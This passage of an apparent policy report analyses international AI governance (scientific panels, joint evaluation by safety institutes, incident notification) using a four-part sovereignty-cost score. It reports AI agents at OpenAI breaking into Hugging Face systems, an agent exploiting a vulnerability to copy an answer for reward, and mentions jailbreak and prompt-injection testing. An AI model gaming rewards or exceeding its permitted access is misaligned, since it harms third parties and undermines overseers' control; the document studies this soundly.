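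Guzman and Meyer conclude that soft law is a spectrum between fully binding treaties and purely political positions. Non-binding promises matter because they create expectations about future conduct. But a state that breaks a binding rule usually suffers more, through lost reputation or retaliation, than a state that breaks a soft one. If so, the scale of obligation still ranks commitments correctly, but the distance between 0 and 3 may be smaller than it looks. A score of 0 means the weakest legal tie, but a government may still find the promise awkward to break.

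They also suggest that a state may choose a non-binding agreement even for something it takes seriously, because such an agreement is easier to revise or abandon if today's rules don't suit future conditions. This fits the testing of AI models well, since a test can become obsolete within months. A voluntary testing agreement therefore does not show that the governments involved regard testing as unimportant.

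Delegated authority can also have more effect than its legal status suggests. Guzman and Meyer describe how the opinions of international tribunals and organisations shape what states expect of one another, even when those opinions are not binding. For example, if the Conference of the Parties to the Council of Europe convention recommended a particular reading of "adequate" oversight, a party could lawfully ignore it but would find it harder to defend doing much less.

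Scholars disagree about what soft law is. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, describe three camps. Legal positivists hold that a rule either binds or does not, which would reduce the scale of obligation to two points. Constructivists, who study how interaction between states shapes their interests, care more about how a rule works once states apply it, so they would find that a score based on the text misses much of what matters. Rationalists think that hard and soft law have different strengths and that states choose between them depending on the circumstances.

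Shaffer and Pollack, who lean towards the rationalists, defend the three dimensions as a tool for understanding the choices states make beforehand. They accept that an agreement can later have effects that nobody predicted. Their defence works well for judging what states will accept, because a government decides whether to sign based on what it expects to lose. The scores are less useful for predicting how much sovereignty a state will have lost after ten years.

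Commitments can also become stronger or weaker over time. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree, they promote rival rules in different organisations, and that this can harden soft rules and soften hard ones. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Something similar could happen if the United States and China backed competing standards for testing AI. If a trade agreement referred to a voluntary standard, that standard might become harder to ignore, and its obligation score would then have to rise.

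### The four-part score

The table defines the levels for all four dimensions. The first three columns simplify Abbott and colleagues' gradations, and the delegation column also draws on Bradley and Kelley's types of delegation.

| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Access depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Expressly voluntary | Nobody could tell whether a state complies | No outside body, or only a forum for talks | Outsiders see only what the state or company chooses to publish |
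| 1 | A recommendation, or a duty only to try | Wide discretion | An outside body studies, tests or advises | Outsiders receive specified information that is not public |
| 2 | Binding, with exemptions or conditions that the state applies for itself | Substantial but limited questions of interpretation | An outside body monitors compliance, or makes rules that a state can decline | Outsiders examine a model or site for themselves, within agreed limits |
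| 3 | Binding without such exemptions | Only narrow questions of interpretation | An outside body makes binding decisions | Outsiders examine weights or other internals, or search sites with few limits |

The total is O + P + D + 2A, where O is obligation, P is precision, D is delegation and A is access depth, and it ranges from 0 to 15. An ordinary right to leave a treaty after giving notice does not lower the obligation score.

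Each score applies to one design of an oversight function, and to a state that hosts the relevant models or chips. Compute monitoring, for example, might mean a confidential register of chips (access depth 1) or visits to declared data centres (access depth 2).

On this scale, the Hiroshima code scores O0 P1 D0 A0, a total of 1. The Council of Europe convention scores O2 P1 D1 A0, a total of 4. It loses a point on obligation because of its exemptions and gets one for delegation because the Conference of the Parties can recommend interpretations. It scores 0 for access because parties report on their own measures and no outsider examines a model or a data centre.

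## Joint scientific assessment of AI risk

The experts who write a joint scientific assessment of AI summarise published evidence and decide nothing, and a government may ignore what they write.

Assessment differs from fact-finding and policy advice, though the three are easily confused. Suppose published studies suggest that AI agents sometimes evade the restrictions their operators set. An assessment would report how strong those studies are and where researchers disagree. Fact-finders would ask a company for the logs showing why one of its agents evaded its restrictions, so they need access to company records that a summary of published work does not require. Policy advisers would advise governments on which law to pass.

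### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two international assessments of AI began at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al.) recounts that the United Kingdom led 28 countries and the EU in launching it, with a narrow scope and a short first mandate. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in France, and the second in February 2026.

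Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. Experts wrote the 2026 edition with full discretion over its content.

Governments back the *International AI Safety Report* by nominating someone to its advisory panel. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, did so for the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated advisers. The 29 countries included China but not the United States. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings, so it has almost no sovereignty cost.

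### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly founded it on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. Under this resolution, the panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one report a year, which may not prescribe policy, and shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Military AI is outside its mandate.

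The UN chose the members through an open call. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, and the UN's digital office and two UN agencies reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest.

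In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of nominees to the UN's AI panel. The list passed 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian nominee, citing his links to a leading state-owned bank.

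The panel held its first meeting in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its members broadly agree with the findings, but none has to endorse every point. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. He added that doing so would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought the restraint made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Under the UN's division of labour, states are supposed to discuss policy at the Global Dialogue.

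The United Nations panel sometimes comes close to giving policy advice. In its preliminary report, the panel wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI reflect more of the world's languages and cultures. It also suggested that national and regional safety institutes may help countries build expertise. Few governments would object to either statement.

### The comparison with climate science

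Both bodies resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. The main difference is who controls the text. IPCC authors write a long report and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then review the summary with the authors and approve it line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but a government can withhold approval until a sentence is made vaguer or removed. In 2014, for example, governments removed from one summary the charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts remained in the longer documents behind it.

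| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |
| Role of governments in choosing people | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members in the General Assembly | Nominate possible authors |
| Final say over the summary | The authors | The members | Governments, line by line |

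Line-by-line approval lowers the sovereignty cost because a government can block any sentence that harms it. It may also weaken the findings, since a sentence is removed if any government objects strongly enough. But once a government has approved a sentence, it can hardly dismiss it as the opinion of foreign scientists. Governments do not approve the two AI bodies' findings in this way, so they cannot delete a finding but remain free to disown it.

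Bengio defended this choice by citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. He recalled that people who had seen it advised the panel to separate the science from the policy.

Even with governments kept out, the members still had to bargain. Ressa said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, "you build toward the center", and she described the report as the minimum that all of them accept. A sceptical member can therefore soften a finding much as a government delegate would. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai was more favourable about the process, and identified the report's true value as the speed with which experts from different countries had reached a consensus.

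Government approval would probably be harder for AI than for climate. Pouget and colleagues observe that the effects of AI are harder to measure and predict, and more closely tied to strategic rivalry. Approval would also take too long for a field that changes so quickly. Ressa said in July that the report's figures, which ran through May, already felt old.

### What a state gives up

A state that accepts a scientific assessment takes on no duty to act, and it does not have to give outsiders access to anything because the experts work from published material. It also does not have to pay, since the General Assembly asked the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The donors to the preliminary report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Most states also gain expertise that they lack at home.

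Joint assessment still has some sovereignty cost, because people can use agreed findings to pressure a government. At the launch, Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know." Ressa, speaking for herself rather than as co-chair, told reporters that if governments failed to act, they would have to take the facts to the public. A government that dislikes a finding may then have to dispute it with 40 scientists in front of its own voters. This is the mildest kind of sovereignty cost in Abbott and Snidal's range, an unwelcome outcome on one issue. It falls mostly on the United States and China, because so many of the findings concern AI developed there.

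States also care who writes the findings. In an early negotiating draft (United Nations, 2025), the sentence establishing the panel did not mention geography. A later draft (United Nations, 2025) added a requirement for "balanced geographic representation" to that sentence, and the final resolution kept the phrase. Negotiators would have had little reason to add it if they thought the experts' origins made no difference.

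The American objection is harder to interpret. The Inquirer reported that the United States refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies, but a panel that summarises published research takes no authority from anyone. The American representative also objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and warned the UN against trying to regulate AI. This suggests distrust of the UN and fear of what might come next, but distrust of the UN cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also stayed off the advisory panel of the 2026 Safety Report, which the UN does not run. The country did not boycott the UN process entirely. A White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, though Brookings described American participation there as working-level, and two Americans sit on the scientific panel in a personal capacity.

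### A brief about one company

The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, came close to fact-finding. It examined a single incident, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and again made no recommendations.

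The brief is still an assessment, judging by its evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on public statements by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But it examined what had gone wrong inside one company a few months earlier, and the panel had no power to check what that company had disclosed.

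METR had seen more, though not everything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They focused on 7 to 13 July, whereas the events in the panel's brief began in May. OpenAI removed some information before publication, but METR stated that none of it was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

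METR (2026) added in the full version of its report that it had not seen OpenAI's own account before publication and had not set out to confirm it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also stressed that METR was answering specific questions and would not fully investigate the causes. The panel was therefore summarising a company's version of events and a short independent look at part of them.

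A right to OpenAI's records would have helped the panel most on the question of training. The panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. OpenAI's investigation had found something similar, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. With the training records, the panel could have counted how often this happened and checked whether anyone at the company had noticed. It could also have examined May and June as closely as METR examined one week in July.

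But the sovereignty cost would have been much higher, because the US government would have had to promise access to the records and then make OpenAI hand them over. Logs that show how an agent broke into a network are useful to anyone who wants to do the same, so the fear Coe and Vaynman describe, of what a rival will learn from an inspection, would apply. Membership would also matter far more, since an objection like Ukraine's, to a panel member with links to a Russian state bank, would then be about who may read an American company's security records.

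Domestic authorities already have this kind of power. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand for evidence, as part of an investigation into the incident. An American state could therefore demand documents that a panel appointed by the General Assembly could not.

### Criticism of the panel

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel misread the incident, because the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They would treat the breach as a matter of corporate liability. They also object to language that gives the agents motives, such as a passage in which the agents "willingly took the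 risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group.

The panel had anticipated part of this criticism. In a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, it explained that words like "goal" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from deliberate corporate choices. It also discussed liability law, though it thought causation and reasonable care would be hard to establish for advanced AI, and it called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson of the incident. The critics are right that the brief's wording sometimes goes beyond its disclaimer about shorthand. Their larger dispute with the panel is partly about facts that only OpenAI's records could settle, such as what its staff knew and which safeguards they left out.

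The panel's definition of AI has also drawn criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares it with earlier ones, such as the OECD's 2019 definition of AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio expects policies that rely on the report to repeat this omission.

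His comparison also shows that the OECD itself dropped "human-defined" in 2023, so the panel continued an existing trend. He also quotes with approval a passage in which the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. But if he is right about the report's influence, a definition that no parliament voted on could still enter national law, which is another reason the sovereignty cost is above zero.

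The sharpest dispute is over the panel's independence. In July 2026 Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues argued that the preliminary report did not establish that independence, and in October they were still criticising its "structural opacity". The panel replies that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

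These safeguards are reasonably strong against interference by states, but weaker against conflicts of interest involving companies. As Minkara notes, some members come from the private sector. The founding resolution requires members to keep their declarations of interest up to date, but not to publish them. Britain voted for the panel but urged it to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. Publishing these rules would answer some of the criticism at almost no sovereignty cost.

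### The score

Both AI assessments score O0 P0 D1 A0 on the four-part scale, a total of 1. States accept no duties, so there are none to define precisely, and the outside body studies only public material. The IPCC gets the same score because the scale does not record who approves the text.

The most intrusive version would build on Ressa's suggestion at the July launch that official statisticians and independent evaluators have privacy-preserving access to evidence of how AI systems behave in the real world. She did not propose a treaty, but one that obliged states to obtain specified company data for a scientific panel, with an exemption for national security, would score O2 P2 D1 A1, a total of 7 because access depth counts double. If companies handed over the same data voluntarily, the total would be 5.

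## Shared evaluation methods and joint testing

A scientific panel can summarise only the tests that somebody has run, and two tests of the same danger may not be comparable. Governments can address this by cooperating on evaluation, which can mean any of four activities with very different sovereignty costs. The British and Japanese institutes that want to know whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen can again serve as the example.

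- They could publish common methods, such as rules for choosing questions, setting up the model and scoring its answers. No information about any particular model changes hands.
- They could run the same tests separately, each on models in its own country, and exchange scores and settings. They would also have to share the questions, which are sensitive in themselves when the subject is pathogens.
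- They could test one model together, exchanging code, the model's answers and records of what went wrong. If the company has not released the model, the foreign institute also learns what it can do before the public does.
- Japan could accept Britain's result and skip its own test. Perhaps only a short report would cross the border, but the Japanese government would be relying on British officials to judge what is safe in Japan.

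Joint testing has a higher sovereignty cost than shared evaluation methods because outsiders learn more from it. Accepting a foreign test result may reveal less than joint testing, but it means the state gives up a decision it would otherwise make itself.

### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United States was the first chair, according to a 2024 fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. The members agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information more widely. Their mission statement describes the network as a forum,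 and the network has no power over its members.

In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator. The name suits a group whose members disagree about regulation, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what level is acceptable.

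The network completed its first guidance on good practice around the time of its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), keep results comparable, find and fix faults, and draw out a model's full ability. The guidance is voluntary and written for independent evaluators. The members plan to address agents next.

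### The joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024, testing Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published for anyone to download. They used school maths problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and a knowledge test in fourteen languages. They knew the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to try out the procedure.

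All three institutes gave the model eight worked maths examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes compared code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long they let the model reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

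The network's February 2025 exercise tested whether safeguards still work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which covered Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. The list of participants includes every member except the United States. Singapore ran the tests in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts (the requests given to a model). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Each participating institute checked answers in languages its staff knew. On average, they found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside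 English.

A third model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, they disagreed because the AI grader passed an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. An institute that relied on an automatic grader could therefore rate the same model as much safer than an institute that used human reviewers would.

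Some differences arose because a common test of whether a model helps people break the law has to be based on a particular country's law. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that certain prompts did not work as tests of misuse in Canada. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright there since the start of 2016.

In July 2025 the same nine members reported on tests of agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of fraud and data leaks that Singapore led in nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. An agent asked to do something malicious failed even if it carried out only part of the task. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task because someone had hidden a malicious instruction in a file, although it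 would have passed under different rules.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that even in the best combinations of model and risk, agents passed only about 60–70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and topics had changed. The two AI graders disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time.

Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models on two benchmarks. They began with identical settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each then changed some settings to see what happened:

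- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's score and barely affected the other's.
- Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes.
- Faults in the test computers appeared in 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed.

The faults matter most for safety because a low score for hacking may partly reflect a broken test, although the agents could still have solved those tasks by another route.

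South Korea and Singapore later ran their own smaller test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary customer service and office work. Singapore AISI describes the test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

The network's exercises were easy to accept partly because no company or government had much to lose from them. All but one of the models the institutes chose to test had open weights, and the published results of the two later exercises did not show which model had received which score.

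### When two institutes disagree

Debugging could not remove a disagreement in the pilot's reading test. The American institute gave Llama 82.7 out of 100 and the British one gave it 73.3. The margins of error were only 0.3 and 0.4, so chance does not explain the 9.4-point gap. Neither institute had made a mistake, but they had prompted the model differently. The Americans had told it to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the British had used basic instructions and no examples.

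If the test had measured a dangerous skill, and governments had agreed to treat any model scoring above 80 as too dangerous to release, the model would be too dangerous in Washington and acceptable in London. If the developer showed the British result to the Japanese government, officials there would have to consider three possibilities.

1. The gap could be chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a test of that size could not show which side of 80 the model was on.
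2. One institute could have made an error, as in the maths test. Finding it means comparing code and answers.
3. The institutes could have made different choices. Officials must then decide which set-up fits the danger. Someone trying to build a weapon will keep improving the instructions, so the higher score is the better guide to misuse. The lower score may say more about what an ordinary user would get.

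The institutes could easily compare answers to school maths questions. Answers to a pathogen test might contain instructions for making a pathogen, so disagreements would be hardest to resolve on the tests that matter most. Choosing the test set-up is also partly a policy decision. If Japan had promised in advance to accept British results, it would also have accepted Britain's view of how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities.

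### Where method-sharing stops being cheap

A government can share a general testing method without revealing anything about its companies' models, and it can ignore any advice it gets back. Sharing also saves work. But a test of a weapons-related ability can itself contain secrets. Questions written with help from weapons scientists may reveal which steps in making a weapon the scientists consider hardest, so the fear of helping a rival applies to the test as well as to the model.

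The United States made this distinction on the day the network began, when it announced a domestic taskforce, TRAINS, to test models for nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks. Its members came from American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency. The American institute therefore shared a school maths test with foreign colleagues while leading separate domestic work on weapons.

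Canada's institute recommends as much openness as possible, with three exceptions. Evaluators should hold back questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. They should also keep some harmless questions secret, because developers might otherwise train models on them and make the test useless. Its guide would let trusted governments and members of the network see more than the public. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposes similar levels for biology: public, trusted experts only, and private. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should withhold some kinds of information even from the network.

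Governments already behave this way. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models but did not release it publicly. Britain and Canada agreed in October to exchange sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Most members of the network are outside that alliance.

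A common pass mark also raises the sovereignty cost. Without one, each government decides what to do with the test results. Once governments agree that a model with a certain score must not go on sale, whoever designs the test is helping to write the law. Details that were only technical in the pilot, such as the wording of a prompt, could then determine whether a company may sell its product.

### Work outside the network

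The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, has an advantage in that both China and the United States are members. It has published a standard for assessing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes a sequence of setting requirements, preparing data, testing, analysing the results and possibly publishing them. A country can use this sequence to organise an evaluation, but it does not define what counts as dangerous.

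The best-known AI standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet them without anyone testing whether its model could help build a weapon.

In July 2026, at an ITU summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese state research institute, launched its own initiative on evaluating foundation models. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing capacity and benchmarks, according to Brookings. If many countries outside the network joined, the world could end up with two sets of methods, and a good score under one might mean little under the other.

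The two leading powers, the United States and China, have also said they will discuss testing. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, as part of a dialogue that also covers warnings about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September President Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His government's willingness to discuss methods despite this reluctance is fairly good evidence that doing so requires giving up little sovereignty. But given how the United States treats its own allies, the exchange is unlikely to include tests for weapons.

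The broadest recent commitment came on 9 November 2026, when nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluation and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Britain, France, Japan and Canada signed. The United States and China did not, although the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. The declaration leaves national authorities to establish or recognise safety standards, so each government still decides what counts as passing.

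### Accepting another state's result

Mutual recognition is common for ordinary products. American and European drug regulators, for example, rely on each other's factory inspections, but they first spent several years assessing each other's inspectors.

Frontier AI has barely reached the preparatory stage. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments said they would develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. They also agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, but neither promised to accept the other's test of a model.

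The amount of sovereignty given up by making such a promise would vary widely between states. A country with no testing staff has no findings of its own to set aside, and a foreign result may be much better than nothing. Britain and the United States would have to set aside the findings of institutes they had built to do this testing. They would also have to trust the foreign institute to test its own country's companies as hard as anyone else's, and the pilot showed how much a score can vary even when testers are honest.

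### Do shared methods check anything?

A sceptic could say that common methods are easy to accept because they check so little. A government could follow all of the network's guidance while a company on its territory withheld a dangerous model from outsiders, who would know how to test it but have no right to do so.

This is correct for unreleased models. The American and British institutes examined one in 2024, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the American company Anthropic. But MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests", and they could do so only because they had access to the model before release.

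The objection is weaker for released models. If a company publishes a score with the exact settings, any competent institute can repeat the test once the model is on sale and check the score. The company may have changed the model since publishing the score, but a large discrepancy would still be embarrassing.

Access to a model is also less useful without shared methods than the sceptic assumes. In the pilot, three friendly institutes had access to the same model but got different results until they compared their code. If American and Chinese inspectors got different results for a model that one side wanted to restrict, each government could dismiss the other's result as a bad test. Inspectors will need shared methods once they are let into a laboratory, although having those methods will not secure them access.

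### The score

The table scores five designs on the four-part scale, with access depth again counting double.

| Design | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Access depth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common guidance on methods | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Joint test of a model that outsiders can already use | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Same tests run separately, with unpublished results exchanged | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
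| Joint test of an unreleased model | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Binding recognition of foreign results | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The network's guidance scores 2, and its joint exercises score 3. A joint test of an unreleased model scores one point higher than the earlier, loosely described voluntary test because the institutes agree on the settings in advance. The score for recognition assumes a treaty under which a foreign institute's finding determines whether a model passes, with an exemption for national security.

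The first four designs keep their order under any positive weights. Binding recognition stays at the top unless access depth counts more than four times as much as each legal dimension.

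## Notifying other states of AI incidents

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear about harm when it happens. Three different duties could bring them the news:

- A company reports an incident to its own government.
- A government notifies another government, usually one whose people or systems the incident affected.
- A government notifies an international body, which can then warn everyone else.

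Requiring companies to report AI incidents has no sovereignty cost if their own state imposes the requirement, because that state writes the rule and receives the reports. A duty to notify other governments does have a sovereignty cost, and it depends on company reporting because a government can't pass on incidents it doesn't know about.

### What companies must report

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Examples include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that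 broke into a foreign server and injured nobody would probably not qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. An American company that offers such a model in Europe must therefore report serious incidents to a foreign authority, even though the US government has not agreed to any such requirement.

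These laws define an incident in different ways. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, offered a common definition in the reporting framework it published in February 2025. The framework defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". The framework has 29 criteria for describing what happened, so that officials in different countries can compare reports. But it is voluntary, China is not an OECD member, and the framework sets no severity threshold at which one state must notify another.

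### Who decides, how fast, and what follows

Suppose a treaty on notification covers the earlier example of an American company's model that disables a hospital network in Brazil.

If the US government alone decides which AI incidents are serious enough to report, it can call one an ordinary software fault and say nothing. An agreed list of triggers, such as any interruption of hospital care, leaves it less discretion. It gives up the most control if another state, such as Brazil, or an international body can declare that an incident has occurred, because it must then answer for events it would rather not discuss.

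A 30-day notification deadline gives American officials time to find the cause, repair the fault and decide how much to say. With a 24-hour deadline, they may have to describe a weakness that other attackers can still exploit. The shorter deadline is more useful to Brazil, which needs the warning while the model can still do damage.

The sovereignty cost of notification rises most if the notified state may also investigate the incident. When the United States only sends Brazil a notice, it chooses what to disclose. But if Brazilian officials can also demand the model's logs or question the company's engineers, they have a form of access to the model, and the United States has to worry about what else they will learn.

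### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed in principle to notify each other of AI incidents, but they have settled almost none of these terms. In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping decided in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. The previous official dialogue had taken place two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

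At trade talks in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. The proposal covered incidents that count as threats to national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI part of the talks as the first session of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

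The leaders accepted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), China's foreign ministry announced an agreement to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used the same words but wrote "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House expected the next exchange by November, while China expected it in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

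The U.S. and Chinese governments each described the notification channel in one sentence, and neither defined an incident. Bessent later described it as a direct way for either side to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The actual hotline, which opened in 1963, was a teletype link that let the leaders exchange written messages quickly but did not oblige them to report anything. In 1971, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation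 and could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have agreed to a channel similar to the hotline but have not yet made a similar promise to notify each other of AI incidents.

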